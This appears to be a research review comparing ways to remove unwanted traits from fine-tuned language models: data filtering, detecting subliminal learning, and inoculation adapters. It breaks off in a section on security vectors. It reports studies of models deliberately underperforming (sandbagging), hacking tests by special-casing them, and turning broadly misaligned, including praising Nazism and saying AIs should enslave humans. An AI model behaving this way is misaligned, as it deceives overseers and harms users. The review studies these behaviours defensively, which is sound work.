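# Removing unwanted behaviour from fine-tuned models: adapters compared with data filtering

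## Unwanted traits in fine-tuning and the three points at which they can be removed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a style or specialist knowledge. The model often also learns behaviour that the developer did not mean to teach. For example, a model trained on coding exercises can learn careless security habits (the unwanted trait) along with a programming language (the wanted trait). A developer can reduce or remove the unwanted trait by changing the data before training, by attaching a small removable set of weights (an adapter) during training, or by changing the weights of the finished model. These approaches differ in what the developer has to know beforehand and in how much of the unwanted trait remains afterwards.

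### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects pairs of a prompt and a response, and training adjusts the model's weights until it gives those responses a higher probability. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₖ, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

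loss = − Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The online textbook RLHF Book, in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, notes that fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The main difference is that developers now mask the prompt, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask. Changing a model this way takes little data. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the company is winding the service down and has closed it to new users.

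The loss has one term for each token of the response, and no term depends on why the token is there. Training on a response that is right in one respect and wrong in another therefore reinforces both traits. The effect is stronger where the model initially gave the response a low probability. A model with safety training often gives harmful responses a low probability, and Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* that such a model may pick up harmful behaviour more easily for that reason.

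For *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk built a dataset that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. They took a published collection of dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, used GPT-4.1 to translate the answers into French, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on 5,000 of the results. An answer might, for example, advise a beginner in fluent French to go cave diving alone on the first day. Training on that answer makes the model more likely both to use French, which is wanted, and to give reckless advice, which is not. The unwanted trait also extends beyond sport, because a model trained on such answers becomes harmful on unrelated subjects.

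### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. The best-known demonstration is the insecure-code experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Every response consisted solely of code with a security vulnerability, and no comment or explanation disclosed the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as expected from its training data. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions.

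To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

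In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's prompt explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply, not on the code alone. The second control closely resembles a removal method now known as inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and omits the request at test time.

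Betley and colleagues tested whether stopping training early would help by evaluating another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps. The insecure-code models began to score differently from the secure-code models on measures of alignment at around step 40, when performance on the coding task was still improving. A developer who stopped there would give up part of the wanted trait.

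The size of the effect depends on the data, the model and the training method. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or the extreme-sports recommendations has produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much lower rates when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, with 3.4% of answers misaligned when they trained only a small adapter and 0.3% when they updated all the weights. Full fine-tuning does not always keep the rate this low, since the same model reached about 19% after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt report them as a share of all answers.

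### LoRA adapters

The small adapter in that comparison is a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"), and most of the removal methods that use adapters rely on the same device. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of them. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed to freeze each matrix W and to add the product of two thin matrices to it:

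W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. An input x, which used to give Wx, now gives Wx + BAx. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training changes only A and B. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a constant scaling factor.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 32, the default rank Riché and colleagues use, B and A have 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 entries each, so there are 262,144 numbers to train, about 1.6% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction with rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, cutting the file they had to save for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

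A very small adapter can hold a whole behavioural trait. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) builds on earlier work that induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter on one layer.

Because BA is a separate term added to W, anyone who has it can detach it, scale it, or merge it into W and later subtract it to recover W. But if one adapter has learned both French and recklessness, detaching it removes both. To remove an unwanted trait and keep the rest, someone has to train an adapter that contains that trait and as little else as possible.

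### Before, during and after training

Before training, the developer can filter the data by dropping, masking or replacing the examples, or parts of examples, that show the unwanted trait. The training process itself does not need to change. The hard part is finding those examples, and a developer who does not yet know what the model will learn from the data may not know what to look for.

During training, the developer can attach a frozen adapter that already shows the unwanted trait, then discard it before deployment. Riché and colleagues call this an inoculation adapter. With it attached, the combined model already gives the bad responses a fairly high probability, so training pushes the weights that the developer will keep less strongly towards producing them. The developer needs some examples of the trait to train the adapter, but these need not be the ones hidden in the task data.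 For the French dataset, Riché and colleagues trained the adapter on ordinary chat conversations whose answers they had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. Preventative steering is a similar method that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations instead of attaching an adapter.

After training, a developer can remove an unwanted trait by changing the finished weights, either by subtracting an adapter that shows the trait or by training the model further against it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc suppression in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, and distinguish it from the preventative measures that most work on emergent misalignment has pursued. They start from a behaviour that somebody has already observed, as does a developer who first notices the trait in a finished model. That developer's only other option is to train the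 model again from the beginning.

Researchers have used "unlearning" for both of the last two approaches, which blurs the distinction between them. Zhou and colleagues attach a removable set of parameters, called security vectors, during training. They say they aim to prevent learning, not to make a trained model forget, yet they call the quality they measure "unlearning ability". In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "unlearning" to mean training an adapter, for example on toxic text, and then applying it with its sign reversed. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), whose full title includes "unlearning", similarly subtracts one trained adapter from another.

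"Unlearning" is best kept for changes to a model that has already acquired the behaviour. Only the subtraction methods fit that description, because they take weights that have the trait and try to remove it. An adapter attached during training is meant to keep the trait out of the deployed weights.

It can also be unclear what the model is supposed to lose. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes the goal of unlearning with LoRA as removing specific knowledge. He and colleagues make a similar observation about the unlearning literature, much of which deals with knowledge of subjects such as biosecurity. A model learns such knowledge largely in pretraining, from a great many documents. A habit learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples is a different target, so success in removing one is weak evidence about removing the other.

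### Mixed and entangled data

Whether data filtering can work depends on how the two traits are distributed across the dataset's examples. In a mixed dataset, some examples are bad and others are good, so it is at least possible to separate the rows to keep from the rows to drop. Epifano's dataset, for example, combines 6,849 answers giving bad medical advice with 6,849 harmless chat conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the unfiltered mixture gave a misalignment rate of 28.5%.

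In an entangled dataset, every example shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait. A perfect detector of dangerous advice would flag all the French answers about extreme sports, for example, so removing the flagged answers would leave no French to train on. Cleaning such a dataset requires masking the harmful passages within each example or writing new answers.

Real datasets can fall in between. Epifano's bad medical answers are harmful, but they are the only answers in the mixture chosen to teach the model about medicine, so deleting them removes some of the model's practice at the task.

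The clean-data reference is a model fine-tuned on data that show only the wanted trait. Other methods can be compared with it to see how close they come to perfect cleaning. Riché and colleagues call theirs SFT(Safe). For the French case, they had GPT-4.1 write a second, harmless set of answers in French and trained on those. They reasonably describe the result as "oracle-like", because a developer who already had such data could simply train on them. The reference is therefore a basis for comparison, not a competing method. A real filter usually does worse because it misses some bad examples and removes some good ones.

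### Measuring what remains

Residual behaviour is whatever is left of the unwanted trait after a removal method, as measured by a stated test. A raw rate is hard to interpret alone, because 6% is a good result if plain fine-tuning gives 40% and a poor one if it gives 7%. Riché and colleagues put the rate on a common scale, which they call suppression strength:

suppression strength = (trait after plain fine-tuning − trait after the method) / (trait after plain fine-tuning − trait before fine-tuning)

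"Plain fine-tuning" means training on the same flawed data with no countermeasure. Suppose the model gives harmful answers 2% of the time before fine-tuning, 40% after plain fine-tuning, and 6% after fine-tuning with the method. The suppression strength is (40 − 6) / (40 − 2) = 34/38, or about 0.89. A score of 1 means the trait is back to its level before fine-tuning, and 0 means the method had no effect. A negative score means the method made the trait worse than plain fine-tuning did.

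The clean-data reference does not define either end of this scale, so it gets a score like any other model. If it gave harmful answers 4% of the time (also an invented figure), it would score 36/38, or about 0.95. The method's 0.89 would then be fairly close to the score perfect data could achieve, closer than its distance from 1 suggests.

The score becomes unreliable when plain fine-tuning barely produces the trait. In the invented example, an error of one percentage point in the method's rate changes the score by less than 0.03. With the 3.4% rate that Drake and Eberstadt measured after plain fine-tuning, and assuming a rate of zero before training, the same error changes it by 0.29.

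A score also applies only to the test that produced it. A model can do well on ordinary questions and still misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger, a feature that brings the trait back. A trait that is absent during the test can also return after further training.

Suppression strength also doesn't measure whether the model learned the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues point out that a learning rate of zero prevents emergent misalignment completely. The weights never change, so the unwanted trait stays at its original level and the method scores a perfect 1, but the model has not learned to answer in French. They therefore plot the unwanted trait against the wanted one for every method they test.

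## Data filtering: how examples are chosen and how a trait survives

A developer who filters data has to decide which examples are bad and what to do with them. Some methods identify bad examples from the text alone. Others also consider the model the developer will train, because the same example can change one model a great deal and another hardly at all.

### Judges and classifiers

The simplest method is to have a language model read each example and judge whether it shows the unwanted trait. The developer can describe the trait in ordinary words and does not need access to the target model's weights.

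How well filtering works depends on the trait. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 1,000 labelled examples. Half were harmless questions and answers, a quarter were sycophantic business advice, which flatters the user's bad ideas, and a quarter were coding answers that showed sandbagging, meaning that the assistant deliberately did worse than it could. One classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging examples. Its prompt listed warning signs that fit sycophancy better, such as an overconfident tone, and rewriting it in neutral wording raised the figure to 9%. A deliberately mediocre program looks much like an honest attempt that turned out mediocre, so a classifier that reads one answer at a time has little evidence to tell them apart.

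### Scores from activations and gradients

A second group of methods uses the target model itself. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, represented a character trait such as malice or sycophancy as a direction in the model's internal activations, which they called a persona vector. They then scored training examples by their projection difference:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

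Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would give before fine-tuning. The activations a(x, y) and a(x, y′) come from one chosen layer as the model processes each answer. A high score means the training answer lies further along the trait direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

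As a hypothetical example, suppose a malicious answer projects 3.0 onto the vector for malice. If the model's own answer projects 0.5, the score is the difference, 2.5. If the model's own answer is almost as malicious and projects 2.8, the score is only 0.2, because training on the example would make the model little more malicious than it already is.

Generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes time. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also tried skipping this step and using v · a(x, y) alone, which they call the vector filter. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference.

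Influence functions approach the problem from the other end. They start from a behaviour and attribute it to training examples, by estimating how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on example z changes with the weights, and ∇φ does the same for the behaviour φ. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for the loss's curvature. Researchers commonly use the loss on one sample answer as φ, and the method then tends to pick out examples that superficially resemble that answer. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, an answer recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. The standard method traced it to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Their method, Concept Influence, uses the activation of a persona vector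 as φ instead, and traced the same answer to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Not counting the time needed to invert H, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for the same 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues also show that the projection difference roughly approximates Concept Influence. Replacing both H and a second matrix, which links the test prompt to the training example, with the identity matrix gives approximately the projection difference.

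To compare the methods, the researchers built four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had a judge rate the retrained model for "evil". Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially in every case, and Concept Influence did best. The scores that take little compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples look like the behaviour the judge was rating. On the faulty maths, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Arithmetic mistakes do not look malicious, even when training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways.

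Filtering has given encouraging results on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on everything raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

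All of these scores require someone to name the trait beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two kinds of training text that teach a model false facts. One kind produces more misalignment than the other. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for all seven facts, and it may have just picked up a compliant style, because the prompt used to generate one kind told the model to assert the claim without qualification. The paper concludes that such a detector cannot flag a dataset whose failure nobody anticipated, which is the case that matters most in practice.

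*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on bad answers and one on good answers from the same field, so that changes that come only from training on medicine or law cancel out. But the developer has to train the misaligned model first, and needs a dataset of good answers as well as the bad one.

### Forecasting misalignment from the data

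Chen and colleagues try to predict, before any training, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

Their forecaster first uses GPT-5 to search the dataset and write a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second step scores how strongly those patterns push towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines these scores with how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

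Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on stronger models and new datasets, where it reached an AUROC of 0.80. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster is better at comparing datasets than at predicting how different models will react to the same one. Comparing datasets is the more useful ability for a developer choosing data.

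They then used the forecasts for filtering. In each round, a classifier is given each example with the forecast and the reasoning behind it, and drops examples that show a predicted failure. Filtering stops when no predicted risk exceeds its normal level. With the forecast and reasoning, the classifier found more of the sandbagging examples in the labelled mixture, but still only 21%.

The main test used 1,000 conversations that had passed content moderation, taken from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset. It compared four versions of this data: unfiltered, with a random 50% removed, filtered by a classifier without forecasts, and filtered with forecasts. Four target models were fine-tuned on each version and then given multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option. Induced misalignment is the rise in how often a model picks that option, averaged over 15 failure modes.

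Filtering with forecasts gave the lowest induced misalignment on all four models, though it only tied with the plain classifier on Qwen3.5-9B. Removing a random half gave the highest on three of the four. That comparison is unfair, however, because the forecast-based filter removed only 244 examples and the random baseline removed 500. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another control for some of the models, deleting 244 examples at random:

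| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-based, 756 kept | Random, 756 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

On GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than deleting selected ones, and random deletion did better again when the selection was repeated. The effects are also small. Chen and colleagues treat a shift of about half a percentage point as too small to matter in practice, and only the improvement on Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than that.

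They also audited GPT-4.1 in simulated conversations of up to 30 turns. Another model rated how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on unfiltered data and 2.91 after forecast-based filtering. The difference between the last two is indistinguishable from zero.

Ordinary UltraChat data contain little misalignment to remove, so I don't think this shows that the filter fails. When Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of the 1,000 examples with sycophantic business advice, forecast-based filtering cut the induced misalignment, again measured on the multiple-choice test, by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

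### Dropping, masking and rewriting

Once a filter has flagged an example, the developer can drop it, mask part of it or rewrite it. Each option affects the loss terms for the answer's tokens differently.

Dropping an example removes all of its loss terms, including those that teach the wanted trait, while masking removes only the terms for selected tokens. The model still reads the masked words as context for what follows, but it is not trained to produce them. If a French answer describes diving equipment correctly and then recommends diving alone, the developer can mask the recommendation and keep the rest. This requires a filter that can locate the harm within an answer, which is harder than flagging the whole answer.

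Rewriting replaces the bad tokens with good ones. It preserves the most training on the task, but it also takes the most resources, and the model that writes the new text may have unwanted traits of its own.

### What filter errors leave behind

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 500 are bad. A filter catches 90% of the bad examples and wrongly removes 2% of the good ones. It drops 450 bad examples and 190 of the 9,500 good ones. The developer then trains on 9,360 examples, 50 of them bad, so the bad share falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

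The filter has removed 640 examples, 30% of which were good. Even a low error rate on good examples removes many of them when they outnumber the bad ones by 19 to 1. Missing bad examples can be much worse. If the filter caught only 21% of them, as the best classifier condition did for sandbagging, 395 would remain among 9,705 examples, or about 4%, compared with 5% before filtering.

The number of bad examples that remain is also an imperfect guide to how much of the behaviour remains, because some bad examples have more effect than others. Kowal and colleagues found that training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and the selected subset gave a score roughly ten times higher. Fifty missed examples might therefore have very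 little effect or quite a lot, depending on which examples they are and how far the good data dilute them. The missed examples will not be a random sample, since a filter misses the ones it rates as least suspicious.

### When every example carries both traits

Filtering has a different effect on entangled data, such as Riché and colleagues' 5,000 reckless French answers. A filter that catches 90% of the bad examples would leave 500 answers, all of them reckless, so the developer would lose nine tenths of the French data without reducing the proportion of bad examples in it.

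Better scores do not help here, because finding the bad examples is no longer the problem. Masking can save some of the French if the reckless advice is in separate sentences, but often the same words express both traits. The remaining option is to rewrite the examples, which amounts to building the clean-data reference.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering can also miss harmful examples because they may contain nothing visibly harmful. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this with subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher produced, although the data have no visible connection with the trait.

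In Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which removed 23–38% of the replies, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned the student on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about owls, and then asked it in various ways to name its favourite animal. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

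The effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. For an input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

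Δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η ‖J(x)δ‖²

This can never be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. The content of the data affects only how far the student moves. If the student has a different base model, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, and the argument no longer holds.

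The theorem does not show that the student will change noticeably. It also concerns a teacher with changed weights, whereas the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. To explain that case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

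Subliminal learning also works through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, under a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal. A judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed words associated with the animal. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from an unprompted teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and about 2 to 3 points each for elephants and wolves, and it was not significant for owls.

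Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. An unprompted teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the preference.

Rewriting answers to clean a dataset can introduce an unwanted trait, even when the rewriting is faithful, if the model that rewrites them has that trait and shares a base with the model in training. A rewriter from another family should be safer, though perhaps not completely safe. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work in which natural-language data carried a trait between different architectures, and suggests that number sequences may be a poor medium for such transfer.

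Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment can transfer similarly to harmless animal preferences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful medical or sports answers, producing a teacher that gave misaligned answers 83% of the time. The teacher then answered a broad set of harmless prompts, and a judge removed any misaligned replies. A student trained on the remaining replies gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. A judge can miss mildly bad advice, so the student may have learned some of this misalignment from the content of the replies. When the teacher solved mathematics problems instead, which leave less room for bad advice, the student's rate was 26%.

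Askin and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, at a higher rate than with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the student's misaligned answers before each update discarded 15–20% of all its answers but did not change the final rate. In this set-up the trait comes from the teacher's probabilities, which filtering the text does not change.

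#### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is more fragile than it first appeared. They repeated the number experiment on open models and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent when they updated all the weights.

How often the student showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. The researchers trained one Qwen student, using its default prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. At rank 32, the student named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, compared with 9% before training. The rate fell to 20% with a prompt for ChatGPT and to 13% with an empty prompt.

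Nief and colleagues call this an unstable channel for passing on behaviour, which seems right for deliberate attacks. That instability is less reassuring for a developer who uses LoRA and keeps the same system prompt in deployment, as is common. Nief and colleagues' finding about full fine-tuning is also hard to check against the strongest results, because Askin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and the other two teams, Cloud and colleagues and Gisler and colleagues, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service updates the weights.

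Other work suggests that the effect is broad where it does occur. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found it in every task they tried, including listing names, listing minerals and summarising news stories, but its strength varied greatly. With news summaries, a preference for whales passed almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass at all. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that when an image generator used the student to process its prompts, an animal preference the student had learned from numbers changed the pictures.

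#### Defences against subliminal learning

Masking can prevent subliminal learning if the developer knows which tokens to mask. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait is transmitted largely through "divergence tokens", the few tokens that teachers with different traits would have written differently. Masking these eliminated the effect. But finding them requires knowing the trait, and a developer who knows the trait can test the teacher for it directly.

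Egan and colleagues designed a method that does not need this knowledge. The suspect teacher produces several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the same base model on each one separately. This gives a set of weight updates with mean Δ̄ and a matrix S that describes how they vary. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The idea is that the trait is about equally strong in every update, while the skills differ from task to task. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks what varies between updates and leaves what is constant. The developer can then remove the remaining direction from an update, or exaggerate it to find out what the trait is. With strong exaggeration, the model began to mention its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is.

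In the experiments, a suitable setting removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Egan and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 adapters, and always used the same system prompt to give the teacher its trait. The method also relies on the trait being present in every dataset, so it may miss a trait that appears only under a trigger.

Amjith and colleagues propose a method called weight lens, which needs only one trained model and identified the hidden trait in nearly every student they tested. Tools like these matter because the student may not end up with exactly the trait the teacher had, and a test for that trait could miss the change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often shifted towards colours related to the teacher's, sometimes more than towards the teacher's own.

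A simpler precaution for most developers, suggested by Gisler and colleagues, is to record which model produced the data and test that model for unwanted traits. If a developer suspects that the model has such a trait, using data from an unrelated model is probably better than applying a stricter filter.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

A trait can also survive because the filter examines the wrong part of each example. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases each, one of them wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack.

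The researchers generated solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. The model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected ones that did not hack and used a judge to remove any remaining hacks. A manual search then found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code.

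Then they fine-tuned the model on these examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data instead, hacking fell.

The reasoning that came before the code seems to explain this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the faulty test but then wrote the correct function. Training reinforced the reasoning along with the code, so the model learned to think about hacking without being asked to.

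Subliminal learning could have been responsible instead, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training, but stayed higher than after training with the prompt left in. Since some of the effect carried over to other models, it was not purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had generated the data, so subliminal learning may have contributed.

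They report that training on honest solutions without the prompt that asked for hacks produced nearly as much hacking as normal training on nothing but hacks. This is less striking than it looks, because the "normal" training kept that prompt. As a reader pointed out in the comments, keeping it teaches the model to hack when told to. This is in effect inoculation prompting, which tends to suppress the trait when the request is absent.

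Other readers suggested training on the code alone, with the reasoning removed, and Azarbal agreed that this would be informative. If the reasoning is the cause, masking it should remove most of the effect, so this would also be the natural remedy. The experiment covers one kind of coding task and a small dataset, and Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

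*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a more realistic setting. The models it describes learned to hack in Anthropic's own coding environments and became misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested training on episodes with the hacks removed, and Askin and colleagues cite the result as a case where such filtering failed to remove the misalignment. The remaining episodes still came from a model that had learned to hack, so they could have carried the trait in their reasoning, subliminally, or both.

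## Adapters that carry the trait during training and are then discarded

Data filtering has little to offer when every example shows both traits, or when nobody can tell which examples are bad. A developer can instead keep all the data and train with a LoRA adapter attached that already shows the unwanted trait. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
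2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second set of weights on the flawed task data.
3. Discard the adapter and deploy the model with the second set of weights.

If the second set of weights is also a LoRA adapter, a layer that used to compute Wx computes this during the second step:

Wx + BᵤAᵤx + BₜAₜx

BᵤAᵤ is the frozen adapter for the unwanted trait. Training changes only the task adapter, BₜAₜ. The deployed layer computes Wx + BₜAₜx.

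### Why less of the trait reaches the deployed weights

At each position in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of token k and pₖ is its probability, the gradient of the loss at that position is

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − Qₖ

where Qₖ is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for every other token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) uses this formula, in which Q can be any target distribution, to compare different fine-tuning losses. For the token in the data the gradient is p − 1, so training pushes its logit up with a strength of 1 − p. A token that the model already expects gets almost no push.

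Suppose a training answer tells a beginner to dive "alone", and the original model gives that word a probability p of 0.05. The push is 1 − p, or 0.95. If the frozen adapter raises p to 0.90, the push falls to 0.10. The gradients on the other tokens shrink too, because their sizes also add up to 1 − p. The task adapter's update from this word should therefore be much smaller, though not by exactly the same factor, because the frozen adapter also changes the activations inside the network.

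A simplified calculation shows how much of the trait would remain at the end of training. It assumes that only two words are possible here, "alone" and "accompanied", and that the two adapters' effects on the logits add up. The odds of "alone" start at 1 to 19. The frozen adapter raises them to 9 to 1, and training continues until they reach 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. The task adapter therefore multiplies the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.1. When the developer removes the frozen adapter, the odds fall to 1/19 × 19/9 = 1/9, a probability of 0.10. In plain fine-tuning, the task adapter would produce the whole increase, and the deployed model would output "alone" 95% of the time.

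This effect should not apply to the wanted trait as long as the frozen adapter does not show it. An adapter trained on malicious answers in English does little to make a French opening more likely, so training still pushes the model strongly towards French. Later in the answer, the model already has the preceding French words as context and mostly has to predict what the answer will recommend. This may be why training can separate the two traits even when every answer shows both.

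Riché and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their experiments with inoculation adapters. In most of their nine setups, the loss at the start of task training was lower with the adapter attached, so the adapter made the flawed data more predictable. They suggest the method also works because whatever the task adapter still learns about the unwanted trait builds on the frozen adapter, and may stop working when the frozen adapter is removed. What the task adapter learns about the wanted trait can stop working for the same reason.

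### Security vectors

Zhou and colleagues at Fudan University published a version of this method in 2023. They implemented their "security vectors" as a LoRA adapter, which stayed frozen while the model learned the task in its own weights rather than in a second adapter.

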